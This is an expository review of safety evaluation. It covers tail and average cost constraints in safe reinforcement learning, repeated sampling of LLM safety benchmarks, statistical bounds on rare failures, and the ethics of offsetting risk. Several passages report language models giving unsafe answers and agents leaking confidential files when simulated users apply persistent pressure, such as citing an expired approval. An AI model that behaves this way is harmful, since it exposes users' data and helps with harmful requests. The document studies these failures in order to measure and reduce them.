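In *SteinGate*, Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that the reward lost by keeping episodes within budget varied widely among navigation tasks. Their method compares the costs of recent episodes with a pattern that the designer has declared safe. If the estimated risk is too high, training ignores reward and only reduces cost. They trained each method for ten million steps with a budget of 25, and recorded the share of episodes within budget and the reward in those episodes over the last fifth of training. In PointCircle1, the robot follows a circular path and has to stay inside a safe region.

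| Method | PointGoal1: within budget | Reward | PointCircle1: within budget | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 26% | 19.2 | 78% | 47.2 |
| Sauté RL | 56% | 14.3 | 99% | 41.3 |
| EVO | 99% | 3.7 | 99% | 44.3 |
| SteinGate | 99% | 9.8 | 99% | 46.2 |

SteinGate earned about half as much reward as CPO on PointGoal1, but only 2% less on PointCircle1. On PointGoal1, the loss also depended on the method, since SteinGate earned more than twice as much as EVO at the same level of compliance.

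EVO's original results look better. In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report "zero constraint violations" with a reward comparable to CPO's. But their graphs compare average cost with the limit, and the theorem behind the claim guarantees only that expected cost stays within the limit. Chemingui and colleagues also had to choose several EVO settings that weren't documented in its released code, so other settings might have produced a higher reward.

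The share of episodes within budget doesn't show how far the others exceeded it. If the 1.3% of SteinGate's PointGoal1 episodes that exceeded the budget had each incurred a cost of 1,000, its worst-10% average would have been at least 130. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a milder case on Ant, where one method breached its budget in 18% of episodes and another in 36%. The first method's breaches were about twice as large, so the average excess over all episodes was the same.

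In some cases the worst episodes can be made safer without losing reward. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, trained agents to play a survival game in which violations include killing harmless creatures. In their per-episode method, reward counts only while the episode stays within its budget of violations. With a budget of one, and at about the same mean reward, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.04 violations under this method, 1.14 under Lagrangian training and 2.20 when the agent maximised a fixed weighted sum of reward and violations. Agents that saw the running totals but still maximised a weighted sum did not match the per-episode result, so the gain came from the objective. Lagrangian training, which constrained only the mean, came close.

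Hou and colleagues compared seven methods on five tasks, with five training runs each. Of the 175 final policies, 18 met the limit on mean cost but exceeded it in the worst of 20 test episodes. On PointGoal1, their method BCPPO earned a reward of 17.4 with an average worst-episode cost of 0.17 per step, below the limit of 0.65. PPO-Lagrangian earned slightly more, 18.8, but its worst episodes averaged a cost of 2.01 per step.

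Tetteh and Fleming couldn't find a success like this on navigation, but the cost here was artificial. It combined a small penalty for forceful actions with a large one whenever the overall size of the sensor readings passed a threshold, and it didn't count contact with hazards. The result therefore doesn't show that a robot can avoid obstacles in its path with as little loss of performance. It does suggest that how cost is defined may matter more than whether the task is navigation or locomotion.

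### Consequences for the choice of constraint

The locomotion results are a fair argument for average constraints, because a low enough mean kept the tail safe and the simpler training objective worked at least as well as a tail constraint. A designer still has to measure the tail to know whether a given mean is low enough, unless the mean is so low that the inequality guarantees a safe tail. In Tetteh and Fleming's comparisons of standard algorithms and OQ-SAC on navigation, no method got its mean cost below 8.

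The results support measuring the worst episodes more clearly than they support training with tail constraints. Measuring them exposed CPO's failure on PointGoal1, but WCSAC trained against the tail on Hopper and still exceeded the limit by a factor of seven. Requiring every episode to comply runs into the same difficulty. Sauté RL aims for this, but 44% of its PointGoal1 episodes were over budget in experiments by Chemingui and colleagues.

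A strict test is useful even when every available policy fails it, because the designer then knows not to deploy any of them. Longer training or better exploration may produce a policy that passes, but if some layouts have no safe route to the goal, the designer will have to change the task.

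## What repeated tests reveal and what they can certify

Tetteh and Fleming ran each finished robot policy for 100 or 200 episodes. With a language model, an evaluator also has to decide how to divide the runs among prompts. A thousand answers can come from 1,000 prompts with one answer each, or from ten prompts with 100 answers each. The two tests may give the same average failure rate but support very different conclusions about safety.

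### Three ways to count failures

Let pᵢ be the probability that a system fails on prompt i in one run, and sᵢ the probability that it succeeds. If runs are independent, three common scores are

failure rate per response = average of pᵢ,

Fail@k = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ,

pass^k = average of sᵢᵏ,

where each average covers all prompts. Fail@k is the expected share of prompts on which the system fails at least once in k runs, and pass^k is the expected share on which it succeeds every time.

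Fail@k and pass^k add up to 100% if every run without a failure counts as a success. But many tests involve agents (here, language models that act through tools such as email or a database), and these tests often count a run as a success only if the agent also finishes its task. An agent that does nothing then scores zero on both measures.

An evaluator with n runs of a prompt can estimate pass^k for any k up to n. Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues (2026), in *DUMA-Bench*, use a formula from an earlier benchmark, τ-bench. With c successes, it divides the number of ways to choose k successful runs by the number of ways to choose any k runs:

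pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k).

If four of five runs succeed, the estimate is 80% for k = 1, 60% for k = 2 (six of the ten possible pairs) and 0% for k = 5.

Suppose two models each fail 1% of the time on average across 1,000 prompts. One has a 1% chance of failing on each prompt, while the other always fails on ten prompts and never on the remaining 990.

| Runs per prompt | Scattered model: prompts that fail at least once | Concentrated model: prompts that fail at least once |
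|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 49 | 10 |
| 25 | 222 | 10 |
| 100 | 634 | 10 |

After 100 runs per prompt, Fail@k is about 63% for the scattered model and 1% for the concentrated one. For some risks the scattered model is that much worse, since an attacker could get an answer to any of the 1,000 prompts by resubmitting it. But the concentrated model is worse for someone whose ordinary work involves one of its ten bad prompts. The concentrated model is easier to repair, though, because running each prompt once exposes every failure.

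Every other model with the same average lies between these two. For an average failure rate p,

p ≤ Fail@k ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The minimum occurs when each prompt either always fails or never fails, and the maximum when all prompts have the same failure probability. If an evaluator publishes only the average, the true value could therefore lie anywhere in a wide range.

### How failures spread across prompts

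Real models fall well inside this range. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark. Without a safety prompt (an instruction to refuse harmful requests), 93 of the 1,565 answers were unsafe (5.9%) across the first five answers to each request. Extending the test to 25 answers per request raised the rate only to 6.2%, but it raised the number of requests with at least one unsafe answer from 36 to 57. With a short safety prompt, the rate was about 0.6% at both five and 25 answers per request, and the number of requests with at least one unsafe answer rose from four to six.

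Their larger experiment used the 5,694 prompts of AIRBench, a safety benchmark based on the risks named in regulations and company policies. They collected five answers to each prompt in a short test, then a separate 150 in a long one. Qwen's failure rate was 7.50% in the short test and 7.54% in the long one, but the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, another small model, the rate stayed at 0.63% while the number of such prompts rose from 84 to 290. Of the 4,923 prompts on which Qwen had no failures in the short test, 790 produced at least one in the long test.

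*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on agents. Each test configuration pairs a workplace scenario with a type of attack. For example, a simulated user may cite an expired approval when asking the agent to share a confidential file. The study ran each configuration up to ten times on 13 models. GPT-5.6 Sol, the safest, failed on 3% of configurations with one run and on 11% with ten. For GPT-4o, the share rose from 23% to 51%.

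| Test | Runs per prompt or configuration | Average failure rate (lowest possible Fail@k) | Observed Fail@k | Highest possible Fail@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, Qwen, no safety prompt | 25 | 6.2% | 18% | 80% |
| AIRBench, Qwen | 150 | 7.5% | 27% | Over 99.9% |
| AIRBench, Gemma | 150 | 0.6% | 5% | 61% |
| BLINDSPOT, GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 | 3% | 11% | 26% |
| BLINDSPOT, GPT-4o | 10 | 23% | 51% | 93% |

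In all five tests, failures recurred on the same prompts far more often than an even spread would produce. Yet a single run per prompt would have missed most of the prompts that can fail. Successes are also spread unevenly. In DUMA-Bench, an agent passes a run only if it meets all of the task's security requirements, such as not refunding an unverified customer. Aleksandrov and colleagues report pass^k, the rate at which an agent passes all k runs of a task, as 72% for one run and 60% for five. If every task had the same chance of success, the second figure would have been about 20%.

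Repeating tests mainly helps locate failures. It shouldn't change the average failure rate, since an estimate from three independent answers to each prompt is unbiased, though noisy. However, Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, reports that estimated failure probabilities rose with the number of runs. The flat rates on AIRBench and StrongREJECT suggest that the rise was not a general effect of repetition.

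That earlier study compared four models on about 225 prompts. The shallow test took three answers per prompt at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random. The deep test took 100 answers at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Models with similar benchmark scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two in the deep test. But the two tests also used different scoring and temperatures, so repetition may explain only part of the gap.

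Repeating a short test many times can't replace a longer one. In BLINDSPOT, GPT-4o behaved unsafely in 5% of attacks that Asif and colleagues stopped after one turn, and in 22% of those that ran to the end. The rate fell from 22% to 11% when the simulated user's messages did not depend on the agent's replies. An evaluator could run a fixed script a thousand times and never reach the situations in which a persistent user gets the agent to behave unsafely.

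Fail@k is also very sensitive to false alarms. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, and its errors are independent. After 150 runs, about 14% of the prompts that a model always answers safely would have at least one apparent failure. The AIRBench result for Gemma was only 5%, so false alarms there must have been rarer than this or confined to particular prompts. They may still account for some of the 290 failing prompts. When one author scored 200 answers by hand, about 19% of those the automated judge had flagged turned out to be acceptable.

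Running every prompt 150 times takes a lot of compute, so Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict which prompts most needed that many runs. They trained a classifier on the results of the short test and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. For Qwen, the top tenth of this ranking contained 25% of the failures that the long test later exposed, two and a half times as many as a random tenth would. Choosing the prompts most similar to known failures worked nearly as well. These methods help find problems, but three quarters of the hidden failures lay outside the top tenth of the ranking, and Broadwater and Broadwater warn that a low score does not establish that a prompt is safe.

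### When one run has many criteria

Averaging can also happen within a single run. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a joint exercise with its Korean counterpart. Agents did routine work, such as writing welcome emails for new employees from files that also contained passwords. For each task, the institutes wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, some for correctness and some for safety. Each institute ran 11 scenarios ten times per model.

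In Singapore's runs, the strongest model met 85% of the correctness criteria and 84% of the safety criteria, but only 43 of 109 runs (39%) were fully correct and fully safe. This share is lower because about nine criteria applied to each run, and a run had to meet all of them to be perfect. If the model had met each criterion independently with a probability of 85%, about 21% of runs would have been perfect. The actual share was higher because mistakes clustered in the same runs.

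Baek, Noh and colleagues report a later round, with 12 scenarios and a different set of models, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Depending on the model, the scenarios and the institute, agents met 80% to 100% of the safety criteria, while 15% to 58% of runs were fully correct and safe.

The share of perfect runs is a strict measure that counts correctness errors and safety failures alike. In the first exercise, 19 of the strongest model's 66 imperfect runs met every safety criterion and failed only on correctness. The average over criteria is too lenient, because an agent that leaks a password still scores 80% if it handles four other items properly. For data leaks, the share of fully safe runs is a better measure than either, and for the strongest model it was 57%.

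Even that share can make an agent that accomplishes little look safer than it is. An agent that never sends an email can't leak anything in it, so the institutes marked criteria for steps the agent never took as not applicable and left them out of the safety score. In Korea's runs, this removed 82% of the safety criteria for the weakest model, so its safety score of 60% came from only 47 judgements.

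*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models on two benchmarks, with five runs of each task, and averages three scores into one measure of reliability. Consistency measures whether repeated runs have similar outcomes, steps and costs. Robustness measures whether performance holds up when faults occur or instructions are rephrased. Predictability measures whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.

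They deliberately leave safety out of this average. They call safety violations a "tail phenomenon" and give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. In an overall average, good scores for consistency or robustness could offset that harm. The consistency score could even reward harm that recurs on every run of a task, because one part of it is (2s − 1)², where s is the task's success rate, and this equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. With enough runs, the concentrated model from the earlier example would score 1 on this part and the scattered model 0.96.

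The separate safety score is still an expectation, however:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity, given a violation].

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. An agent with a serious violation in 1% of runs therefore scores 0.99, as does one with minor violations in 4% of runs. Requiring a minimum safety score would limit average severity, so harmless runs would still offset harmful ones.

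Results on the project's website show that a combined safety score can hide a violation. On Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which simulates customer service for an airline, the top agent has a safety score of 1.00. Its compliance score is 0.99, so it violated a rule at least once. These scores are consistent with one medium-severity violation in 130 runs, which would give a safety score of 0.996 before rounding. Rabanser and colleagues also publish the frequency and severity of violations beside the combined score, so readers can see what it leaves out.

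### What a clean test proves

Suppose a system completes n independent runs without a failure. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred clean runs give an upper bound of 3%, and 10,000 give 0.03%. A service with a million runs a year could have a failure rate of 0.03% and about 300 failures a year, and still have a 5% chance of passing the test of 10,000 without a single failure.

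For small n, 3/n is too high, but the exact bound on the failure rate is still high. It is 45% after five clean answers to a prompt and falls to 2% after 150.

Testing many prompts bounds only their average failure rate, so it does not solve this problem. If an evaluator draws 1,000 prompts at random from those that users send and gets one safe answer to each, the average failure rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. For any particular prompt, one safe answer only shows, at the same confidence, that the failure rate is below 95%. The confidence bound in HC-RLHF had the same limitation.

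An evaluator who wants a guarantee for each of 1,000 prompts needs many runs of every one, and must also allow for luck. At 95% confidence, some of the 1,000 bounds are likely to be wrong. Dividing the 5% risk of error equally among the prompts changes the bound for each to

ln(1,000/0.05)/n ≈ 9.9/n.

To show that no prompt has a failure probability above 1%, the evaluator would need about 990 clean runs per prompt, or nearly a million in all.

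Safety-critical industries aim for failure rates too low for such tests to establish. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Establishing that rate solely from flights without such an error would take about three billion hours, or 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Engineers in these industries therefore also analyse how a system can fail.

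The 3/n bound assumes independent runs, and runs often share a prompt, a scenario or a software version. In the later Singapore–Korea round, one model was fully safe in all 60 of Singapore's runs of its own scenarios. For 60 independent runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 4.9%. But these were six scenarios with ten runs each. If the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the evaluators really have six independent observations, and the bound is 39%. A common rough correction for cases in between is

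effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 60 runs are worth about 11, and the bound is about 24%.

The 4.9% bound applies to new situations only if they come from the same distribution as the test. It would have been badly wrong as a prediction for the same model on Korea's scenarios, which involved tasks such as publishing reports and booking flights. Only 33 of the model's 55 completed runs on those scenarios in Singapore's test system were fully safe.

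The same scenarios can give different results in different test systems. In the first exercise, both institutes ran the same model on the same scenarios, and the share of fully correct and safe runs was 39% in Singapore and 8% in Korea. With about 110 runs on each side, chance alone is very unlikely to produce a 31-point gap. The Singapore AI Safety Institute attributes the differences to the exercise set-up and to the software that connected the models to their tools. An error margin calculated from either institute's runs would have left out this variation between test systems, which was the larger source of uncertainty.

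The bound is also weaker when the judge misses failures. The automated judge on AIRBench caught 76% of the answers that a human scored as failures. If it caught the same share everywhere, n runs with no recorded failures would give an upper bound of 3/(0.76n), or about 3.9/n. If it consistently missed one kind of harm, no number of runs would reveal it.

None of these bounds reaches zero, so no sample can certify a worst case. A single breach refutes an almost-sure constraint, but a clean test of any length can't rule out a small probability of a breach. The highest cost in a test shows only that the worst case is at least that bad. To guarantee a maximum, a designer needs an argument about how the system works. The argument might be that a motor can't exceed a certain speed, or that every action that could take the total over budget has been removed, as in McMahan and Zhu's method. Tests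 can then check the assumptions behind the argument.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

If a failure happens once in a million runs, an evaluator needs about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Several methods are meant to estimate such rates from smaller tests by replacing some of the missing observations with assumptions.

One approach fits a curve to the failures seen so far and extends it. The BLINDSPOT results show how much the extrapolation depends on the choice of curve. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the reported share of failing configurations is 3% after one run, 6% after three, 8% after five and 11% after ten. Two very different statistical models reproduce these figures.

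In the first model, 3% of configurations fail 60% of the time, 12% fail 10% of the time, and the rest never fail. In the second, failure probabilities follow a beta distribution (a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1) with parameters 0.054 and 1.746. Most configurations then have a tiny failure probability, but none has a failure probability of zero.

| Runs per configuration | Reported | Three groups | Beta distribution |
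|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 6% | 6.1% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 8% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 11% | 10.8% | 11.0% |
| 100 | – | 15% | 21% |
| 1,000 | – | 15% | 30% |
| 1,000,000 | – | 15% | 52% |

Both models fit the data to the nearest percentage point, but their predictions differ by a factor of two at 1,000 runs and by more after that. Ten runs per configuration can't show whether the remaining configurations are safe or fail very rarely. A test with 100 runs might distinguish these two models, but other models would fit the new data equally well and give different predictions for longer tests.

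Another approach makes failures more common during the test and then corrects for the change. Broadwater and Broadwater cite work by Rico Angell and colleagues that uses this method, importance sampling, to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a single query. The evaluator draws answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often. If P(x) is the probability of answer x under the real model and Q(x) its probability under the altered one, then

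P(failure) = the average, over answers from the altered model, of F(x) × P(x)/Q(x),

where F(x) is 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, and each of its harmful answers is 100,000 times as likely as under the real model. Each then counts as 1/100,000 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is one in a million. A thousand answers from the altered model would contain about 100 failures. Testing the real model directly would take about 100 million answers to find as many.

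The evaluator has to know the exact probability of each answer under both models, which is hard to get unless the developer discloses it. The altered model must also produce every kind of failure that the real one can. Suppose the real model also gives a second kind of harmful answer, twice in a million runs, and the alteration doesn't make that kind any more common. A thousand answers will almost certainly contain none of it. The estimate will then be one in a million when the true rate is three in a million, and nothing in the sample would reveal the error.

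For robots in a simulator, an evaluator can instead divide the path to a rare failure into more common stages, a method called multilevel splitting. Suppose a drone comes within a metre of an obstacle in 1% of runs. The evaluator saves those moments and restarts the simulation from them many times. If 1% of the restarts bring the drone within ten centimetres, and 1% of the restarts from there end in a collision, then

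P(collision) = 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = one in a million.

A few thousand short simulations at each stage are enough to estimate each factor.

This works well if dangerous runs pass through the chosen stages and the saved moments are varied enough to represent all the ways of reaching them. Suppose the drone's camera fails once in 100,000 runs, and the drone then flies into a wall at full speed. Such crashes would be ten times as common as those that follow a gradual approach, but the evaluator would probably save only near misses from ordinary flights. Every restart would then begin with a working camera, and the estimate would still be one in a million.

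## When can extra safety in one case make up for a breach in another?

No test can show that a system never fails, so anyone who deploys a useful system accepts, like surgeons and airlines, that it will sometimes do harm. A limit on the average also lets extra safety in one case make up for a breach in another, even if the two cases involve different people. Whether that is acceptable is partly an ethical question, and several industries have had to answer it in practice.

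### The case for offsetting

Risk analysts often multiply the size of a harm by its probability. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) gives the example of a nuclear reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people, which is an expected loss of one life. On this view, any change that lowers the expected loss is an improvement, whoever benefits.

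Suppose a city must choose between two braking systems for its buses. With the first, ten people would die in a year, and with the second, six different people would die. The six could object to the second system because they gain nothing from the safety of the ten. But the ten could object to the first system for the same reason, and there are more of them. If cost measures harm correctly, rejecting the policy with the lower expected cost means more people get hurt.

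Goodall adds that calculating expected harm has a practical advantage, because it always yields an action, while a car that follows strict rules may do something dangerous to avoid breaking one. For example, a car with a rule against hitting other vehicles might accelerate for a 1% chance of avoiding a collision, even though braking would make the collision much less severe.

These are good arguments for preferring less expected harm, but an average constraint doesn't require that. It lets a designer use up any remaining budget, as happens when the delivery robot takes its fast route on a quarter of its trips. To justify the fast trips, the designer would have to show that the extra reward is worth the harm and that the people at risk have no good objection to bearing it.

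### Judging a risk before or after the outcome

A pedestrian hit by a delivery van gains nothing from the extra room that other vans gave other people. Individual complaints like this are central to contractualism, the moral theory that T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). According to contractualism, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each person objects on their own behalf, and we compare the objections one by one, so a million small benefits to different people can't add up to outweigh one person's death.

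Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risk. Suppose driverless vans speed up deliveries for everyone in a city of a million people but kill one resident a year on average, and nobody can predict who. An *ex ante* contractualist considers each person's prospects before the outcome is known. Each resident gets faster deliveries and faces a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death, which is the kind of trade people accept whenever they drive to a shop. On this view, nobody has a strong objection, so the service is permissible.

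An *ex post* contractualist looks at how people end up. Over ten years, somebody is almost certain to die, and that person loses far more than any customer would lose by waiting longer for a parcel. The victim's objection is therefore stronger, and the service has to stop. But the same reasoning would also stop ordinary deliveries, most construction work and air travel, which few people are willing to accept.

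A different weakness of the *ex ante* view is that its verdict depends on what people know. Suppose engineers discover that the vans fail to detect one type of wheelchair, and that only one resident uses it. The expected number of deaths may be the same as before, but that resident now bears nearly all of the risk and can reasonably object. Defenders of the *ex ante* view would welcome this verdict. But under their view, a company also seems to benefit from not looking, since the risk appears evenly spread until somebody checks.

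I think most defenders would agree that the best reply is to use the probabilities a careful company would have found. The company then has to investigate who is at risk before it can claim that everyone shares the risk, because an average failure rate isn't enough to support that claim.

Johann Frick, who defends an *ex ante* view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), argues that each stage of a plan must be justifiable given what is known at that stage. Under one such plan, a lottery picks one person in a million for a fatal medical experiment that will save a hundred others. The plan raises everyone's chance of survival before the draw, but it fails Frick's test because the researchers must then kill a particular person who objects. The delivery vans pass as long as nobody can tell at any stage who the victim will be, or the company stops the van when it can tell.

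The literature on moral offsetting starts from the person who does the harm. In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* (2022), Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity ask whether an act that imposes too much risk can become permissible if the same person reduces risk by a corresponding amount elsewhere. They argue that it sometimes can, but not always.

Whether extra safety in one case can make up for a breach in another depends on whether it changes what happens to the people the breach put at risk. A traveller causes a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions and pays for the prompt removal of another tonne from the air. The removal happens before the emissions can affect the climate much, so arguably no one is harmed. A driver speeds past a school on Monday and drives unusually slowly past it on Tuesday. The breach and the offset sum to zero here too, but the slow driving does nothing for the children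 who were crossing on Monday.

### Pollution that mixes and pollution that stays put

Emissions trading is a practical example of this difference. A government sets a limit on total emissions and issues that number of permits. A factory that can cut its emissions cheaply does so and sells its spare permits to one that can't. Averaging within a single company works similarly. The European Union limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, so a manufacturer can sell a high-emission model if it sells enough low-emission ones.

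Emissions trading makes good sense for carbon dioxide. The gas mixes through the whole atmosphere and stays there for a long time, so a tonne from one chimney warms the planet as much as a tonne from any other. Trading lowers the cost of a given reduction without making the climate worse for anyone.

With other pollutants it matters where the emissions occur. Let eᵢ be the emissions of factory i, and let aⱼᵢ be the exposure that one tonne from that factory causes in neighbourhood j. Then

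exposure in neighbourhood j = sum over all factories i of aⱼᵢ × eᵢ.

If factory 1 emits one tonne less and factory 2 emits one tonne more, the exposure in neighbourhood j changes by aⱼ₂ − aⱼ₁. This change is zero in every neighbourhood only if it doesn't matter which factory emits the tonne. Suppose two factories each emit 100 tonnes of a toxic vapour, and one cuts its emissions to 50 tonnes and sells its unused allowance to the other, which then emits 150. The total is still 200 tonnes, but the area beside the second factory becomes what regulators call a hot spot, where people breathe air with up to 50% more of the vapour than before.

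In *Pollution Trading and Environmental Injustice* (1999), Richard Drury and colleagues describe a rule in the Los Angeles area that let companies avoid installing certain pollution controls if they paid to scrap old, dirty cars. Oil companies used the rule at marine terminals, where vapours escape as tankers load. The cars had spread their pollution over the whole region, but the vapours, which include the carcinogen benzene, mostly affected people living near the terminals. Drury and colleagues also argue that some of the cars would soon have come off the road anyway, in which case part of the reduction in pollution would have happened without the companies' payments.

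A regulator can keep most of the savings from trading and still protect the neighbours by adding a local limit that no permit can override. This raises compliance costs somewhat because it rules out some trades. Aviation regulators have added a similar second limit to their rules on average risk.

### Flights that begin with a hidden failure

A passenger aircraft usually has a backup for any part whose loss would cause a crash. The backup may fail without anyone noticing, which engineers call a latent failure. The aircraft then keeps flying, but losing the main part would now cause a crash. In its 2022 proposal for new rules, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguished between average risk, the risk on a typical flight of a given model, and specific risk, the risk on a particular flight because of a condition such as a latent failure.

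Suppose the probability that a backup has failed unnoticed is 1 in 10,000, and the probability that the main part then fails is 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. If the failures are independent, the average probability of a crash from this cause is

1/10,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in a billion per flight hour.

The average risk meets the usual target for catastrophic failures. But on the one flight in 10,000 that takes off without a working backup, the risk is 1 in 100,000 per hour, which is 10,000 times the average. The working backups on the other 9,999 flights don't protect the passengers on that one.

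The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), published that August, keeps the limits on average risk and adds limits for this situation. It applies to new designs of large passenger and cargo aircraft. A catastrophic failure, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from any single failure. If it could result from two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must also show three things:

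- It is impractical to make the system tolerate further faults, for instance with another backup.
- Once one hidden failure has occurred, the remaining average probability of catastrophe is "remote".
- The combined probability of the hidden failures that could team up with each later failure is no more than 1 in 1,000.

The rule gives a number only for the hidden failures. The FAA's accompanying guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, puts "remote" at about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less, and "extremely improbable" at about 1 in a billion or less. Four possible designs show how the limits interact, assuming that further fault tolerance is impractical. The table gives the average risk and the risk on affected flights, both per flight hour.

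| Design | Hidden failure | Risk on affected flights | Average risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion | Passes |
| B | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in a billion | Fails: affected flights too dangerous |
| C | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion | Fails: hidden failures too common |
| D | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | Fails: average too high |

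Designs A, B and C have the same average risk, so a limit on the average alone would accept all three. Design B is the one most people would worry about, because a ten-hour flight without the backup would have almost a 10% chance of ending in a crash. Design D meets both numerical limits for hidden failures but has ten times the permitted average risk. A regulator who wants to exclude B and D therefore needs both the limit on average risk and the limits for hidden failures.

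Design C is a harder case, because its affected flights are safer than those of Design A. The FAA limits hidden failures as well because it doesn't want aircraft to spend much time one failure away from disaster. The limit also gives some protection against mistaken estimates. If the second failure were really a thousand times more likely than the engineers thought, 1% of all Design C flights would be exposed to it, compared with 0.01% of Design A flights.

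Manufacturers can meet the limit on hidden failures with regular inspections. The probability of a hidden failure is roughly the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks. If a backup fails once in 10 million hours, that probability reaches the limit of 1 in 1,000 after 10,000 hours without a check. Inspecting the backup every 1,000 hours would keep the probability below 1 in 10,000.

The rule still relies on averages. The limit for affected flights is a "residual average probability", so among flights with a given hidden failure, lower risk in good weather can offset higher risk in bad weather. The numbers also partly reflect what manufacturers can achieve. According to the FAA, its advisers settled on "remote" because the parts in such systems had been about that reliable, and a stricter limit could have forced the redesign of systems with acceptable safety records. They chose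 1 in 1,000 after finding that existing designs very rarely exceeded it. A passenger on an affected flight could reasonably object that what manufacturers can achieve shouldn't determine how much risk is acceptable.

The justification must be that the passengers accepted the risk on fair terms. Everyone who boards has the same small chance of being on an affected flight, nobody knows which flights those are, and everyone gets to travel. This reasoning is *ex ante* and works only while the failure stays hidden. If the crew learned before take-off that the backup had failed, the average over other flights would no longer justify exposing these passengers to 10,000 times the usual risk.

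Extra safety elsewhere can't make up for a breach of the ban on catastrophic single failures. Manufacturers following the guidance assume that any single part may fail during a flight, however unlikely, and design the aircraft to survive the failure. Regulators thus combine a limit on the average, a limit for a known kind of bad case and an outright prohibition, and extra safety under one doesn't excuse a breach of another.

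### Safer than human drivers, but for whom?

Developers of driverless cars often compare their cars with human drivers. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, use the term "positive risk balance" for a car that is safer than a human driver, usually judged by its rate of fatal crashes. They add that a credible target should account for how the risk is distributed, including whether it rises for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians.

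Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine a car that halves total road deaths while doubling pedestrian deaths. If 100 people used to die each year, including 20 pedestrians, then 50 now die, including 40 pedestrians. Deaths among everyone else have fallen from 80 to 10. The car is safer on average, but all of the improvement has gone to everyone else, and pedestrians are in more danger than before.

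The average is easier to defend if most people are pedestrians on some days and passengers on others. If everyone divided their time in the same way, everyone's yearly risk would halve, and even someone killed on foot would have had good reason to accept the change beforehand. But some people walk everywhere because they can't afford a car. Their risk would double, and they would get nothing in return.

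So far, the crash data suggest that this is not what happens with Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, reports in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. Lewinsky's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes. The study covered about 50 million miles of driverless travel between 2021 and 2024.

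Waymo publishes separate figures for the people outside its cars. The last two columns below follow from its percentages and are approximate.

| Injury crashes involving | Reduction compared with human drivers | Crashes avoided | Expected with human drivers | With Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93% | 87 | 94 | 7 |
| Cyclists | 86% | 56 | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclists | 82% | 36 | 44 | 8 |

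*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that, as of September, its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have been. The improvement was larger for pedestrians and cyclists than for road users in general, the reverse of what Koopman and Widen imagined.

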